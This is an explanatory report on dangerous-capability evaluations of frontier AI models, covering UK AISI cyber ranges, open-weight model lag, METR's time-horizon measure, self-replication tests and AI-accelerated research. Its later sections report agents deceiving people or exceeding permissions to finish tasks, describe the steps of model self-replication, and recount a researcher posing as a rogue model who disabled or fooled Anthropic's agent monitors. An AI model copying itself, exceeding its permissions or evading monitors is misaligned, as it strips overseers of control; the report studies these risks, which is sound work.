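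AISI records how many steps the agent completes as well as whether it finishes, so the range was useful even before any model could solve it. In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report and 3 of 10 in a later one. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better when the counts are this close.

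AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had updated the model without giving it a new name, so a result for a named model can go out of date before its successor appears. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

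By July 2026, four publicly released closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) had solved The Last Ones. The two most reliable solved it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The range could still show differences in reliability but was no longer hard enough to show the limits of the best models.

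### Zero Energy

AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The Last Ones also has a deliberately planted way in, so a route is certain to exist, but in Zero Energy the agent has to find weaknesses that nobody meant to put there.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before a fault in the testing infrastructure stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI tested these models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what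 the public could do with them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 notes that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The perfect score therefore overstates how well the model would do on the network as AISI designed it, though it is unclear by how much.

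AISI's report on Zero Energy covers only OpenAI's models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, but neither completed AISI's hardest range. These results can't show whether the newest models from Anthropic and Google are ahead of OpenAI's or behind.

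### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software. An agent pays no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company, so it can try one thing after another until something works. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Zero Energy is better protected, but nobody was watching for intruders there either.

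Detection could greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and at each one defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An agent that never fails at a step would still complete the attack only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance of detection at each step, it would succeed 72% of the time. Tests on a range without defenders can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer probably varies a great deal between companies.

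Even if the odds of success are low, an attacker who doesn't care which company they get into can afford many attempts at $50 a run. With a 19% chance each time, attacks on ten similar networks would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The missing defenders are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a model could break into a particular well-guarded target than to doubt that it could do widespread harm.

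After its April tests, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The results on Zero Energy support a broader conclusion, because the Astra models got past stronger controls and found their own way through. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

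An agent that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a similar defended one, so a failure on an undefended range can be more informative than a success. This holds only if the testers drew out the model's full ability and the agent failed at something relevant, which was not the case when Mythos Preview first attempted Cooling Tower. The strongest models now succeed on undefended ranges, so AISI needs ranges with defenders. In April it announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

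### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI needs the developer's cooperation to switch off a closed model's safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and remove its safeguards. Evaluators therefore estimate how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. This lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards.

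AISI finds a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counts the months between their release dates. In July 2026 it estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both ends of the new estimate come from GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the ranges. In its own evaluation, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

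The other open model in AISI's study, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyber tasks. V4-Pro was therefore further behind on that range than AISI's headline estimate suggests.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap, using its own index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's December study of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggests a shorter gap.

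| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
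| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Three newer AISI ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months | AISI |

Part of the variation comes from the tests. GLM-5.2 was further behind on a long attack than on single challenges, and AISI can't tell from the runs whether this was because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it was worse at keeping a long plan on track. AISI also gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks.

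Even on one range, the gap between models depends on whether evaluators compare average runs or best runs. When AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. The institutes did not convert this gap into months, but Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so by AISI's usual method Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Its best run implies a shorter gap, since it finished the range once in ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it.

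Kimi K3 looked weaker on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working exploit and gets credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best models is therefore much wider when only complete exploits are counted than when partial progress is included.

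The size of the gap also depends on which dates are used. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but did not publish the weights until November. The gap with Mythos 5 is four months by the release date and five by the date the weights were published, which better indicates when Moonshot lost control of the model. Epoch AI's figure is similarly ambiguous. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". That means March or April if counted back from their October newsletter, or January or February if counted back from the model's August launch.

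Closed models have also improved in jumps. After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 raised the standard in April 2026, any open model that could not match them fell another month behind every month, even if it was improving. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a closed model released after that jump, and AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held".

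The open models' lower prices narrow the gap in practice. AISI estimates that a full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone using V4-Pro could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

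A model that is months behind the frontier can still do serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders also benefit from such models. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on US models had blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

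### Fraud and other less technical crime

Many online crimes require little or no hacking. In early 2026 AISI published a framework for measuring how much text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Fraud depends on deceiving people, so a program can rarely score it by checking for a hidden string, as it would in a capture-the-flag task. Evaluators have to judge how useful the model's help would be to a criminal, which is more like grading a virology protocol. Because the framework covers only text, it does not measure what fraudsters could do with cloned voices or faked video.

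## Measuring autonomy by the length of task a model can finish

METR measures a model's autonomy by the length of task it can finish alone, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's software tasks, the length at which models succeed half the time grew from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Internal OpenAI figures suggest that in everyday research work, agents succeed half the time only on much shorter tasks.

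METR calls this length the model's time horizon. AISI's trend for cyber tasks is the same kind of measure, based on expert hours and an 80% success rate.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score as passed or failed. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Alexander Barry breaks these down by source in a March 2026 analysis for METR. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 157, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems in which the solver tries to get the best result possible. The other 66 are very short tasks, some of which take a person about a second. METR keeps roughly 85% of the suite private.

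METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

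Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup using a small, separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six to eight times on each task in the suite. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

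t is the time a person needs to finish the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

For a model with a horizon of 2 hours and b = 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the odds fall from 1 to about 0.30, a 23% chance of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Reaching those odds requires halving the 2-hour task length about 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

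METR estimates h and b separately for each model. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so that a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate the result. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve each time.

The 80% horizon can be a small fraction of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate.

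### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human needs for the task. They measure the task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. METR finds that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write code in one attempt. An agent can also run all night without finishing its task.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a typical long task, because each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

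The 50% success rate partly reflects which tasks the model can do. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Letting an agent retry after a failure therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success, because many failures are on tasks that the agent fails every time.

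The human times also come from people who were new to the problem. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to much less than two hours of work for an employee who already knows the code.

### The record since 2025

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes. METR argued at the time that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge needed for any single step. The later published version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It estimates that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have grown faster since 2024.

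By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1 METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty somewhat. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*.

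| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
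| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

All of these figures use the 1.1 suite. The Opus 4.6 figure, from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), includes a correction that METR made on March 3, 2026. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which slightly flattened all of the curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the figures for the other recent models in the table are probably a little high.

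The new suite also made progress look faster. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which corresponds to roughly sevenfold growth a year. The starting date matters even more. On the new estimates, the doubling time is 89 days from 2024 (roughly 17-fold growth a year) and 196 days from 2019 (roughly fourfold), though the 2019 trend uses older estimates for the earliest models. The old and new suites share 155 tasks, so the new results are not an independent replication of the old ones, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

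Models soon outgrew the new suite too. Opus 4.6 was tested on 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 14 that it solved at least once and four that it solved reliably. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but thought agents were unlikely to still be failing half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

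METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some of the open-ended tasks called for judgment, and models did worse than people on them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

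A working week is roughly what the trend would predict for GPT-6 Astra. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February gives about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. But the working-week figure is a round number with no interval, and 40 hours also lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6. A doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between METR's two January estimates for recent years, so it is weak evidence that progress has sped up since then.

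### How much the statistics matter

Barry's analysis for METR tested how far the estimate for Opus 4.6 moves under other reasonable choices. Most of them lower it.

| Choice | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
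| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because counting more of the model's attempts as successes lowers its horizon by three hours. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and fitting these failures flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, and the suite has too few very long tasks to constrain it. The flattening also lowers the 80% horizon. Without the easy failures, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 almost doubles, to more than two hours.

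The fall on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on several of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine. If so, the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. He estimates that correcting for this would probably lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but says he is very unsure.

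Another flaw in the human times has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. It is therefore unclear whether more accurate human times would make the best models look stronger or weaker.

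The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This makes sense because if METR had overestimated every task's length by half, every horizon would be too high by half and the growth rate would be unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but only METR has the data to check this.

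Barry responds to worries about the modeling by saying that estimates from alternative models mostly stay within METR's published intervals, which are very wide. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, one that often shifts the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. He also concedes that the time a task takes a human is a very imperfect proxy for how difficult it is for a model.

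Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined that proxy in October 2026, using the 228 tasks and results for 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. They found that difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

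Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so this criticism affects past estimates more than current ones. They do not dispute the exponential trend.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, their estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good guide to how models compare on these tasks, even where the length in minutes is misleading.

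On the scale of ability, the same progress is close to a straight line, and it becomes exponential when converted into human time. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, so none can show whether ability is growing exponentially. Human time at least has a meaning outside the test. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off or rise sharply among METR's newest tasks, which are much longer than the ones they studied. Going from one-day tasks to one-week tasks could then be much easier or much harder than earlier increases of the same proportion.

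### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and mostly come with a program that checks for success. Much paid work has none of these features. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. An agent's code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers.

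Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different absolute lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The measure means little in some fields, such as video understanding, where METR found little relationship between how long a task took people and whether models succeeded.

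In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI (2026) gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

METR accepts most of this criticism. Its page on time horizons says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because the test tasks are clean. The open-ended tasks in the November update are partly an attempt to address this limitation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change and was not surprised that models did poorly on such tasks.

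### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on how often agents finish the company's research tasks without help.

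Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A single time horizon for "research" hides differences between types of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, as Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports.

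METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons if each range is represented by its geometric midpoint. The March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The October figures imply about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon rose only slightly. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie well below the range of the data.

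Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, focuses on the 80% horizon. His comparisons imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whose data he takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He compares these with 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he matches the models instead.

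The 26.7 hours Naam uses is an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and not a METR measurement. The figure looks too high compared with METR's reported results. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is a tenth of that, as it was for Opus 4.6, then its 80% horizon is about 4 hours. That is still 20 times OpenAI's figure.

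Some of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure time. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would need. OpenAI estimates human effort, and if its estimates are for researchers who already know the company's code, the same job will count as shorter. Real requests also include some that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Such requests lower the 80% horizon most. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, an agent that completed all the rest would only just reach 80%.

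The two kinds of figure are relevant to different threat models. An agent can check for itself whether it has broken into a network, so horizons on clean tasks are the better guide to that danger, though they don't measure how well defenders respond. An agent that replaced a research team would have to handle vague requests, unfamiliar code and results that are hard to verify. Success rates inside the companies are better evidence for that threat, even though the companies choose which rates to publish.

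## Self-replication, and how far AI speeds up AI research

Evaluators pay special attention to self-replication and the ability to speed up AI research because each could make other risks harder to contain. If a model can copy itself to outside machines and keep running there, its developer may be unable to shut it down. If models speed up AI research, other dangerous abilities arrive sooner, leaving developers and governments less time to prepare. By the end of 2025, models had many of the separate skills that replication requires. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

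### The parts of replication

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published in April 2025, divides replication into four parts. An agent has to obtain computing power and the money to pay for it, get hold of its own weights, install and start a copy on the new machines, and keep that copy running for a long time. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families, some with easier and harder versions.

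Models of early 2025 could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and take model weights from behind simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies of themselves that would last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted.

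The scoring was generous because a model needed to succeed only once in ten attempts to pass a task. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts will pass a task about half the time. The scores show what the models could do at least occasionally, but not how reliably they could do it.

AISI's 2025 trends report found that models' success rate on the institute's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework report reached a similar view. For self-replication, it placed most models in the green zone, certain reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) in the yellow zone, and none in the red zone. These results all predate the models of 2026.

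### From the parts to the whole

If an agent has a 60% chance of success at each of the four parts and gets one try at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. With ten independent tries at each part, it would almost never fail. Its overall chance of success therefore depends on whether it can try again after a failure. An agent can try another cloud provider if one rejects its payment, but a failed attempt to steal weights may alert the security team.

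Separate tests can also make replication look harder than it is. An agent needs only one way to complete each part, and an agent built on an open-weight model can download its weights instead of stealing them. But each test starts fresh, while in a real attempt an early mistake can cause trouble later. For example, weeks after an agent opens an account under a false identity, the provider might close it, shutting down the copy running there.

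AISI's cyber tests offer some evidence of how soon models can complete a whole task once they can do its parts. Claude Mythos Preview had mastered the institute's longest single tasks but still usually failed to finish The Last Ones. Newer models closed that gap within months. If self-replication develops in the same way, success on the separate steps is an early warning that models may manage the full process within months.

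### Agents inside four companies

METR has studied a related danger, rogue deployments at the companies that build the models. It defines a rogue deployment as a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents would not necessarily have to leave the company, since they could run on its own machines.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was a pilot assessment of this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2025) had set out a plan the previous November to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so an assessment at release can come too late.

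METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. It then considered what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether an attempt would get past the safeguards. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on ability included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR also collected incidents from public reports, the companies, and its own tests.

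To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. METR still thought this would be very hard for a model of the time. The monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the researcher almost immediately. A model would have had to do similar planning in written reasoning that the monitors could read.

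METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It inferred motive from agents' tendency to deceive people or exceed their permissions to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

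The reassuring part of that conclusion may no longer hold. The assessment covered agents in use in February and March, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### Tests of research judgment

The same assessment found that when progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks aimed at that weakness.

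In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first task is close to the work METR does, so its staff are well qualified to grade it. But the result, zero useful designs, does not show how close the models came to producing one. The result would also mean less if METR's staff rejected most of one another's ideas, as researchers in many fields do. The philosophy task tests whether a model can recognize good work when no program can check the answer. A model in charge of research would have to do this constantly.

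Training methods may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the result, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

These results are evidence that models cannot yet run a research program alone. They are much weaker evidence about how far models speed up a program that people run, because agents could save researchers a great deal of time on coding and experiments while people still choose the direction.

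### Simple measures of a speedup

Companies can ask their staff how much AI helps, but the answers may be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized a staff survey for its size, framing and coarse questions. Its own earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

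Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the figure would imply for research as a whole (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Every standard economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. If Claude writes longer code than people do, the true gain could be much smaller.

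### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took a more direct approach by examining whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. This evidence covers the combined effect of people, computing and AI on the company's results, whereas a capability test measures what one model can do. METR therefore had to estimate how much of any change was due to AI.

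METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

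METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

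METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though some researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

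### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to avoid revealing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

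That reason is plausible, since data showing which methods work would be valuable to a rival. But the redactions make it hard to judge other explanations for the speedup. In METR's report, one Anthropic researcher gave a "favored interpretation" that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the interpretation itself. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

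METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The Frontier Risk Report involved much less secrecy. The four companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

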